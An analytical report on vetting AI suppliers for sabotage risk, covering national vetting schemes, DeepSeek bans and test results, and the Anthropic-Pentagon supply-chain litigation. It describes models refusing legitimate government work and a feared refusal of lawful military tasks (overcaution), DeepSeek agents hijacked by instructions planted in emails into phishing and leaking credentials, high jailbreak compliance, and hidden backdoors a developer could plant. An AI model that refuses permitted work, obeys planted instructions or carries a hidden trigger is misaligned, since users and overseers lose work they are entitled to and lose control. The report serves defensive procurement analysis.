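To calculate what a scan result means, a buyer needs a starting estimate of how likely the supplier was to plant a fault, and that estimate can only come from what the buyer knows about the supplier. Official vetting schemes cover mostly the same questions: who owns and controls the company, what its home government can compel it to do, what access it keeps after the sale, how it has behaved, and how hard it would be to replace. None of the schemes produces a percentage, but the answers help a buyer choose between a guess of 1% and one of 10%.

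### The questions, as Australia puts them

Australia's Department of Home Affairs sets out the questions in detail in its *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Risk Assessment Guidance*, which it wrote for medium and large organisations generally. Since July 2025, federal bodies have had to follow the guidance when they buy technology that handles official or classified information (Pollock, 2025, *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement*).

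The buyer starts with a questionnaire, which should take 60 to 90 minutes to complete using public sources. If the supplier's ultimate owner comes from a Five Eyes country (the intelligence-sharing group of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), the buyer goes straight to ordinary cyber-security checks. For any other owner, the buyer checks whether the home country's government could compel the company to hand over data, and whether Australia has publicly blamed that country for a cyber attack or imposed sanctions on it. If none of these applies, the buyer checks for state shareholdings above 50%, politically connected executives and unusual state funding.

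A supplier that raises any of these concerns gets a full assessment only if its product connects to the internet or the buyer's systems, gives a third party access, or collects unusual amounts of data. A self-hosted model on a standalone machine could therefore be bought without a full assessment, whoever made it.

In the full assessment, the buyer multiplies intent by capability. Intent combines the hazard of the supplier's home country with the restrictions other governments have placed on the supplier. Capability is the access the product gives. If a ministry rates hostile intent "probable" and a hosted model's access "significant", the department's grid gives a "high" threat. If the ministry ran the same model on isolated machines and could lower the access rating to "limited", the threat would fall to "low", because a hostile government could do less through the supplier.

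A second grid combines likelihood with consequence, which works badly for sabotage. It rates an event with a probability of 5% or less and extreme consequences as "medium", the same as a likely event with low consequences. A buyer who looks only at the final label would treat a small chance of losing a power grid the same as a likely but minor problem.

The department also tells buyers to consider how much they depend on a single supplier and what would happen if the service stopped. It counts arbitrary suspension of a service as sabotage, although a supplier can do this openly.

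Past conduct is harder to score. The department treats other governments' restrictions as a warning sign, but notes that some countries restrict trade arbitrarily when relations worsen. DeepSeek's record with regulators is also ambiguous. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) recounts that the company told Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The next day, Italy banned it from processing Italian users' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator and resumed service within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement. A company that complies only under pressure is a poor partner for a buyer with little leverage, but many companies with no interest in sabotage behave the same way.

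### Who decides, and what a supplier can do about it

A private firm can turn down a supplier on a hunch, but when a government excludes one from public contracts, it matters more who makes the decision and whether the supplier can contest it.

| Scheme | Who decides | On what evidence | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian directions to federal agencies | The head of the Department of Home Affairs | Advice from security and technical agencies | Little in advance: Kaspersky says it had no warning or chance to respond |
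| UK debarment list | A government minister | An investigation, which can draw on intelligence | Make representations, then appeal to the High Court over a material mistake of law |
| EU 5G toolbox (2020) | Each member state | Technical quality and exposure to foreign governments | Go to the national courts |
| EU Cybersecurity Act revision (draft) | The European Commission, in the January 2026 version | Coordinated risk assessments | Challenge the decision in the EU's courts |
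| US bans on DeepSeek and similar AI | Congress, a federal department or a state | No common standard | Challenge the law or order in court |

On 4 February 2025, Australia's Home Affairs secretary, Stephanie Foster, ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. She acted on the advice of national security and intelligence agencies, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Her stated reasons were the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the risk that a foreign government could demand it outside the law, not the risk of a planted fault.

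A second direction in October 2025 created a deny list and a way for agencies to share supplier assessments. This time Foster named sabotage among the threats. According to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*, the public list then included TikTok, DeepSeek-based AI and software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Kaspersky had already complained that its ban was based on geopolitics, without any technical assessment of its products, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Australia follows US and bans all Kaspersky antivirus on government devices*. Australia also has a slower procedure for reviewing technology suppliers. Consultation is a key feature of this procedure, and it creates no new legal powers, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Industry factsheet*.

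The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, names no countries. A public body may exclude a bidder that threatens national security, but most bodies outside central government must first notify a minister, who has to agree that the threat exists. A minister can also investigate a supplier and put it on a debarment list, either for all contracts or only for certain kinds. A supplier that appeals against its listing has to show a material mistake of law, so it cannot simply ask the judge to weigh the intelligence again. British ministers can therefore treat two companies from the same country differently, but they have to examine each one.

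The European Union began by advising member states, in its 2020 toolbox for 5G mobile networks, to restrict high-risk suppliers such as the Chinese company Huawei, but some had still not removed the equipment by January 2026 because replacing it is expensive, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026).

That month the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act with binding rules for 18 sectors. Armangau (2026) lists data centres and cloud services within the proposal's scope, so the rules could reach companies that host AI models. The draft covers "non-technical" risks. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), these include the likelihood that a foreign state could influence a supplier to disrupt its service or conceal vulnerabilities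 in its product.

The Commission's version of the act would let it designate a whole country as a cyber-security concern after a risk assessment started by the Commission or at least three member states. One criterion, according to CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, is a country's laws or practices on the advance reporting of vulnerabilities. A government that learns of a flaw before customers do can exploit it in the meantime. Companies under the designated country's control would automatically count as high-risk, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* explains, and would lose access to EU funding and public contracts.

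Several member states questioned whether the EU had the power to act, since national security is a member-state responsibility, according to a Jones Day analysis that Mondaq republished as *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. Spain wanted to keep the decision and base it on objective technical criteria, according to News Ghana's *Spain Resists EU Power to Bar Chinese Tech Suppliers*.

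In late November 2026, EU governments reportedly deleted the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* says regulators would instead concentrate on individual companies and could still ban their equipment. Sector-by-sector assessments would cover risks from foreign governments without singling out any country. The revision is not yet law, and at least one member of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis, has criticised the change.

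In the United States, the Pentagon, NASA, the Department of Energy and Congress separately restricted DeepSeek, according to Christakis and Raj. Wiley Connect's *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers a Wide U.S. Policy Response* adds Virginia, Texas and New York. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 then required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would exclude AI by country, barring federal agencies from buying systems made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea unless an exception applied. Agencies can also exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk under separate, general statutes.

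A company that Congress names in a law has little recourse. Kaspersky argued that an earlier ban on its products punished it without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument in 2018, reasoning that Congress was protecting government networks.

### What Chinese law can compel

Most of the DeepSeek bans rest on where user data goes. When people use the company's own chatbot, their data goes directly to servers in China, with no European company in between, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. DeepSeek has acknowledged this in its privacy policy since February 2025. According to a US congressional report published on govinfo, DeepSeek also sends user data through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which the US government has designated a Chinese military company.

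The legal argument starts from China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support and assist intelligence work. The Florida CFO's *CFO Directive 2025-01* (2025), which bans DeepSeek, quotes Article 16, under which officers may question organisations and "read or collect relevant files". The Australian Department of Home Affairs warns that Chinese agencies can draw on the resources of any organisation if they consider it relevant to national security, and that the law can extend to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On this view, even a well-intentioned Chinese supplier could not refuse to help.

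Defenders of Chinese suppliers reply that the law requires less than this. Article 7 requires only help that is "in accordance with law". Huawei submitted to American regulators an opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law does not let the authorities order a manufacturer to plant backdoors. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, agrees that foreign critics overread the statute. But he thinks its wording matters little, because the Chinese state can pressure a company without relying on it.

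The other reply is that democracies compel companies too. The Australian department concedes this, including for Australia, and proposes seven tests of a legitimate order, including a clear legal basis, independent approval, outside oversight and a way to obtain redress. So whether a company could refuse an improper order and win in court matters more than whether its state has an intelligence law. There is little reason to expect a Chinese AI developer to win such a case against its security services, whichever reading of Article 7 is correct.

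This makes a strong case against putting confidential documents into DeepSeek's hosted service. It shows what the Chinese government could obtain, which is enough for a buyer to act on, though it isn't evidence that anyone has demanded the data. The case is weaker against a self-hosted copy of the weights, since DeepSeek then holds no customer data to surrender, but somebody could still have altered the model before its release.

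The South Australian Government bans products supplied "directly or indirectly" by DeepSeek but exempts open-source language models that run locally, if the entire codebase is available for inspection and the agency takes suitable precautions. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* contains the same exemption. Requiring the model to run locally is sensible because it removes the data problem. Inspecting the codebase achieves less than it appears to, because a backdoor would be in the weights, not the code.

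### What the American evaluation of DeepSeek found

The most detailed official evidence about DeepSeek's models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025), CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and other agencies.

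Some of the tests measured agent hijacking, in which an agent working on a user's task follows malicious instructions in the material it reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

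CAISI also tested the models against jailbreaking, which means wording a harmful request so that a model's safeguards fail. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a separate test, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

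The ratio of 12 means little without a base rate. If the American agents obeyed 1% of planted instructions, DeepSeek's would obey 12%, but if the American agents obeyed 5%, DeepSeek's would obey 60%. CAISI, the tester, also has an interest in the result, because it belongs to a department that promotes American industry and was carrying out a White House plan that called for evaluations of Chinese models. That is a reason to want the tests repeated independently, but small choices in the test design cannot explain a gap between 94% and 8%. The figures apply to models from 2025, so a buyer considering a later version needs new tests.

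The results are strong evidence of weak security. Anyone who can get a hijackable agent to read an email can turn the agent against its owner. This weakness is in the model's weights, so a ministry that relied on the South Australian exemption would keep its data away from DeepSeek's servers but still install the weakness on its own machines.

The evaluation shows very little about intent. A saboteur would prefer a fault that only the saboteur can use, but any criminal who knows a common jailbreak can exploit these weaknesses. A developer that spent less time and money on safety training would produce the same results. The political answers are better evidence of deliberate shaping, since Chinese law requires AI services to follow party values. However, a known censorship rule is different from a hidden fault aimed at a customer. CAISI's tests also did not search for secret triggers, so they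 could neither find nor rule out a backdoor.

A buyer should not use R1-0528 in any agent that reads outside email, whatever the buyer thinks of DeepSeek's motives. The same weakness in a model from Paris or California would justify the same decision. The test results should barely change the buyer's estimate of how likely deliberate sabotage is, because careless developers are much more common than saboteurs and their models would score just as badly.

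### How firms check their suppliers

Companies usually begin with a questionnaire that the supplier fills in. It covers ownership, the location of data, subcontractors and past security incidents, and the contract may make false answers a breach. But a supplier may not know the answers, or may have a commercial reason to leave something out. The Australian department advises buyers to record how confident they are in each answer. Its questions include whether the supplier is reselling a "white label" product from a vendor of concern, which is particularly relevant to AI.

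Large customers often repeat one another's supplier assessments. Brendan Dowling, a deputy secretary at Home Affairs, told iTnews that suppliers found it "a little bit ridiculous" to go through a demanding review for one department and then another a week later. Sharing assessments saves effort on facts such as ownership, which are the same for every customer. The exposure rating is harder to reuse, because a supplier that one department approved to summarise press reports may be unsuitable for a system with access to personnel files.

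Banks and insurers in the EU have firmer obligations under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A financial firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, assess each supplier before signing, and examine whether it depends too heavily on one that would be hard to replace. The firm also needs an exit plan for important functions. If a supplier is outside the EU, the firm has to consider whether courts in the supplier's country would enforce the relevant rules.

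DORA has no list of hostile countries. European supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical, based partly on how hard it is to replace, and then oversee it directly. A financial firm may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. This gives supervisors a company under EU jurisdiction, but not control over its parent. DORA's strength is that it makes banks plan for losing a trusted supplier as well as a suspicious one.

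Under the standard contract clause, American federal contractors must search the government's SAM.gov website at least every three months for new orders excluding suppliers or their products. A contractor that discovers it has supplied or used an excluded product must normally report this within three business days. It must also make a "reasonable inquiry" into its products, but this need not include an audit. The search finds names on a list, so its reliability depends on the contractor's inventory. A diligent contractor can therefore pass every quarterly check while a subcontractor uses an excluded model under another name.

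### Where a country rule fails

Country is the easiest criterion to check. A buyer needs only an afternoon to find out where a company is based, far less time than it takes to test a model. If a hostile government can direct the developer, refusing the product also removes the risk of a backdoor that no test would find. For a system that controls weapons or a power grid, that is enough to justify a strict rule on the supplier's country.

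The rule does nothing to stop intruders, such as the one who attacked Amazon Q. Under Australia's questionnaire, Amazon would have passed the ownership question immediately and the buyer would have moved on to cyber-security checks, which are the right ones for that attack. But the Five Eyes shortcut also lets an Australian buyer finish the questionnaire without asking what the US government could order an American supplier to do.

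Open weights cause a different problem, because a company in one country can retrain a model from another. A rule based on the seller's country would have allowed Composer 2, and one based on the base model's country would have allowed DeepSeek's version of Llama. A buyer with a country rule therefore has to apply it to everyone who trained the model, and decide in advance how much foreign training is too much. Banning every model derived from a Chinese one is a simple rule, but it may exclude a product that a trusted company has retrained and tested thoroughly.

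A country rating also goes out of date. The Australian department recommends reviewing the assessment periodically or after a trigger, such as worsening relations with the supplier's country.

Governments can also use security rules to protect their own industries. Huawei objected that the EU proposal would exclude suppliers by country of origin without technical evidence, which it said breaks the EU's principles of fairness and its trade obligations. Beijing called the designation power blatant protectionism, according to the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *ΕΕ* (2026). Huawei has an obvious interest, and the technical evidence it demands may not exist, since finding a product clean now does not show what a government will order later. But the complaint has some force when a rule excludes a foreign product and allows a domestic one with the same access and weaknesses.

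Christakis and Raj suggest that by keeping DeepSeek's share of the European market low, regulators may have deepened Europe's reliance on American AI without helping European developers. A buyer who replaces a Chinese model with the only available American one is less exposed to the Chinese supplier but more dependent on a single American one.

Politics can also make an official list too lenient. The Netherlands urged its EU partners to consider possible retaliation, and the country designation disappeared from the draft although nobody had shown that Chinese suppliers had become safer. A buyer who waits for the EU to name a country may wait indefinitely. If a country is missing from a list because of trade diplomacy, its absence is no reason to lower the starting estimate from 10% to 1%.

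## Telling sabotage risk from a dispute over terms: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Political pressure can keep a risky supplier off a list of supply-chain risks or put a supplier on one. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, under two statutes, and won in California but lost in Washington. The judges disagreed about whether a law against sabotage also covers a supplier that openly restricts what customers may do with its product.

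### Two statutes and two definitions

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it, to spy on or degrade the system. Pentagon instructions from 2012, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites, describe the adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

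The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), whose power to exclude a supplier is in 41 U.S.C. § 4713. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Most of the litigation was about two differences in wording: "any person" instead of "an adversary", and "manipulate" instead of "subvert".

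| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the saboteur must be | An adversary | Any person |
| Whether malice is needed | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to two of three judges in Washington |
| Which purchases it covers | Technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons | Information-technology products more widely |
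| What the agency must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| What procedure it must follow | Consult procurement officials, put the decision in writing, and tell Congress which milder measures it considered. Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. | Notify the supplier and let it respond, though the agency can act at once if it finds an urgent national security interest |
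| Where Anthropic sued | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

Section 3252 also has narrower effects. The Secretary of War can use it to keep a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems, but not to ban the supplier from other agencies or to make defence contractors end all business with it.

### From contract talks to the courts

Before the dispute, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already contained the two restrictions, and no Pentagon record from before March 2026 treats them as a supply-chain risk.

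In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

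The distrust grew during the talks when an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor that supports the Pentagon, questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials began to doubt that they could rely on Claude during operations. Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and they did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

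On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

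The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal reasoning came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

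Anthropic filed both its cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under § 3252. In her ruling, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she noted that the government had never before applied this label to an American company. The D.C. Circuit had jurisdiction over the § 4713 exclusion and declined to suspend it on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict and considered the financial risk to one company relatively contained.

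The final rulings also went in opposite directions. Lin decided for Anthropic on 27 August and set aside the § 3252 designation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a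 forecast, so buyers and contractors should plan on the exclusion remaining in force.

### The case for the government

Katsas relied mainly on the wording of § 4713. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" must refer to something malicious because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority replied that people can manipulate a product without bad intentions. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority considered this manipulation because it changes how the product works. Katsas read the statute as concerned with what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons, and RedState quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions".

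The practical argument for this reading is that a model's refusal can be as dangerous as sabotage. If a warship uses a model to help identify incoming missiles, and the model refuses because the task resembles something a conscientious developer trained it not to do, the crew is in the same danger as if a saboteur had caused the refusal. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

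The government's supporters add an argument about accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it says a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations, because the people who direct a war should answer to voters. Someone who agrees with Anthropic about autonomous weapons might still not want a supplier to settle the question.

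The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public views on AI. It also concluded that prompt notice of the exclusion and a chance to contest it were fair treatment.

### The case against

Henderson thought Congress had meant § 4713 for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic made a similar complaint in its request for a rehearing, saying that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon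 Label*, 2026).

The objection is serious because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, nearly every commercial language model meets at least part of the definition, and the definition does little to distinguish a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one. The supplier's remaining protection is that the government may exclude it only if doing so is necessary and no milder measure is reasonably available. Judges who are reluctant to second-guess the military on national security are unlikely to enforce that requirement strictly.

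Lin, interpreting the narrower statute, held that § 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, not public positions on contract terms. A technology supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking difficult questions or stubbornly insisting on a clause. If it did, the Pentagon could apply the label to any company it found too arrogant to trust, and the limits Congress wrote into the statute would not constrain it.

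The government's best answer in California was that it feared more than the published terms. It argued that a company with such strong convictions might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery, whatever the contract said. Such a change would be sabotage under either statute. Lin agreed that this was conceivable but found that the government had given no concrete reason to expect it from Anthropic.

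Katsas said that both rulings could stand because the statutes use different words. The wording explains why the judges read "supply-chain risk" differently, but they also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for criticising the government in public. She pointed to Hegseth's post about the company's "arrogance" and to the risk memo, which repeatedly cited Anthropic's statements to the press. She also held that the government should have heard Anthropic before designating it under § 3252. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision about Hesai, which the government had labelled a Chinese military company without first giving it a chance to respond.

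### What the facts support

Michael's memo mainly warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. It also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. Neither can happen to a delivered Claude model, which is static and which Anthropic cannot access. In later filings, the government told the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government abandoned the claim in the D.C. Circuit case as well.

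Anthropic could have corrected the mistake quickly, but it didn't see the memo until after it had sued. Where secrecy allows, a buyer can avoid the same error by showing the supplier its technical claims before acting on them. The buyer also needs to check the supplier's answer. The Pentagon could have done this itself because it ran the systems in question.

The remaining concern is about future versions of the model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Every developer has that power, but the Pentagon tests each new version on prompts based on its intended uses before installing it. Lin treated this testing as a strong safeguard because the government offered no evidence that it was inadequate. But it is a weaker safeguard against backdoors than she suggests, because a realistic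 test can easily miss a trigger that only the saboteur knows.

Testing works much better against the open restrictions that started the dispute. Anthropic had announced which uses it opposed, so a tester would know where to look. If the model refuses to help with lawful targeting tasks, a few hundred varied prompts on that subject should reveal it. Unusual situations could still produce a refusal that nobody anticipated. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But other suppliers' language models are unpredictable too, so this is a reason to keep a human or a conventional program as a fallback in critical systems, whichever company supplies the model.

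The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks for government users. The best documented is the CDC episode of 2025, which involved the commercial version. Such refusals show that a developer's safeguards can obstruct legitimate public work, but they are weak evidence about the military version, whose monitoring tool cannot intervene. Anthropic's head of public sector said that, apart from the argument over usage limits, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The government did not dispute this.

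The two courts also differed on whether Anthropic can enforce its terms. Lin found that the military usage policy is purely contractual and that the company has no technical means of enforcing it. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic cannot enforce its terms on a model it has already delivered but could train the next one to refuse prohibited uses. The buyer can test that next model to find out whether Anthropic has done so.

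Michael's memo also accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in military operations. He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two limits. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations. Even so, a commander has good reason to reject a system that might require a phone call to a supplier during a mission. The Pentagon could have acted on this serious objection just by refusing the proposed terms.

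Michael has since described the problem as one of terms. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely" supply-chain risks because the company's terms of service ruled out things the Pentagon needed, such as weapons development (the remarks are reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). RedState's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, however, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed. Whichever account is right, Michael was describing restrictions that the Pentagon could read in advance.

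### What a buyer should record

A buyer in a similar dispute should list each concern separately, because a single label such as "untrustworthy" hides the differences between them. For each concern, the buyer should record whether the supplier would be acting secretly or enforcing a declared limit, whether the supplier could do what the buyer fears, what evidence there is that it intends to, and whether a milder measure would be enough. The table applies these questions to the Pentagon's concerns. The last column contains suggestions, not findings by either court.

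| Concern | Hidden or declared | Ability | Evidence of intent | Milder measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables or changes Claude during an operation | Hidden | None over a delivered model | None | Confirm that the system is isolated |
| A new version contains a secret restriction | Hidden | Yes, as with any developer | None beyond the company's strong convictions | Keep the approved version until the new one passes its tests |
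| Claude refuses a lawful military task because of its training | Declared, if the developer has announced the limit | Yes, before delivery | Anthropic openly opposes two uses | Test those tasks and give them to another system |
| The contract forbids a use the Pentagon wants | Declared | Legal rather than technical | Anthropic says so | Negotiate, or buy elsewhere |

Every developer can tamper with its next model. That ability does not show intent, and on its own it gives a buyer no reason to exclude one supplier and keep the others. But knowing what developers could do helps the buyer decide which safeguards it needs for all of them.

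Open disagreement is also weak evidence of a plan to sabotage. A supplier that secretly wanted to block autonomous weapons would do better to sign the contract and say nothing, because a public refusal invites scrutiny and may lose it the customer. The government can fairly reply that strong convictions give a company a motive. Suppose the buyer initially puts the chance of sabotage at 1%. If saboteurs are twice as likely as honest suppliers to refuse a term in public, a refusal raises that estimate to about 2%, and if both are equally likely to refuse, it stays at 1%. Raising it to 10% would take stronger evidence, such as an undisclosed change to a product or a false answer about who can access the product.

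The buyer has to seriously consider milder measures. Hegseth stated that none was reasonably available, but Lin found no discussion of any in the Pentagon's records, and the letters to Congress lacked the explanation that § 3252 requires. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to do so. The government objected that this would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. That concern is reasonable, but Michael did not raise it in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted the Pentagon's finding that immediate exclusion was the only reasonable option.

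A milder measure also spares people outside the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the announcements, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. If a ministry's real complaint is that a model refuses certain tasks, it can keep the model out of the systems that perform those tasks without affecting anyone else. The government can also settle its rights of use in the contract, before anyone depends on the product.

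Someone other than the negotiator should write the risk assessment. Pentagon rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while bargaining with Anthropic over the same terms. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation, though the regulation had not changed. A negotiator may sincerely come to see a stubborn supplier as a dangerous one, so the buyer needs a second opinion from someone with no stake in the deal.

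Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February and announced it on 27 February, but the memo justifying it was dated 2 March. Lin took this order as a sign that officials had written the reasons to fit the decision. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it an unacceptable threat, and other agencies discussed working with it on Mythos, a newer model. A buyer that believes a supplier may sabotage its systems should act on that belief or record why it doesn't.

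### What contractors must do now

Anthropic's victory in California does not lift the exclusion order under § 4713. National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion order as in force unless a court or the Pentagon changes it. They may not use Anthropic products in Pentagon work, and the original 180-day removal period ended in early September. They also have to comply with any reporting duties and certification requests that apply to their contracts.

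To certify honestly, a contractor also has to look for indirect uses, such as a subcontractor's coding assistant that runs on Claude. It should read each certificate closely before signing, because a statement that it uses no Anthropic products in Pentagon contracts is much narrower than a statement that it uses none anywhere in the company.

Some contractors may be relying on an assurance that no longer protects them. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the California case said the designation under § 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. It also records a statement that contractors could keep using Claude for other agencies and commercial customers. The assurance about coding tools concerned only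 § 3252, but the order under § 4713 covers the use of Anthropic products in Pentagon work. A contractor that still uses Claude for such coding should stop or get written permission from its contracting officer.

Lin's judgment bars most agencies from carrying out the president's order, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his wider boycott. A company with Pentagon contracts can therefore keep using Claude for civilian agencies and private customers if it can reliably separate that work from its Pentagon work. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests considering whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. That goes further than the order requires, but it may be cheaper for a small contractor whose staff use the same computers and tools for every customer.

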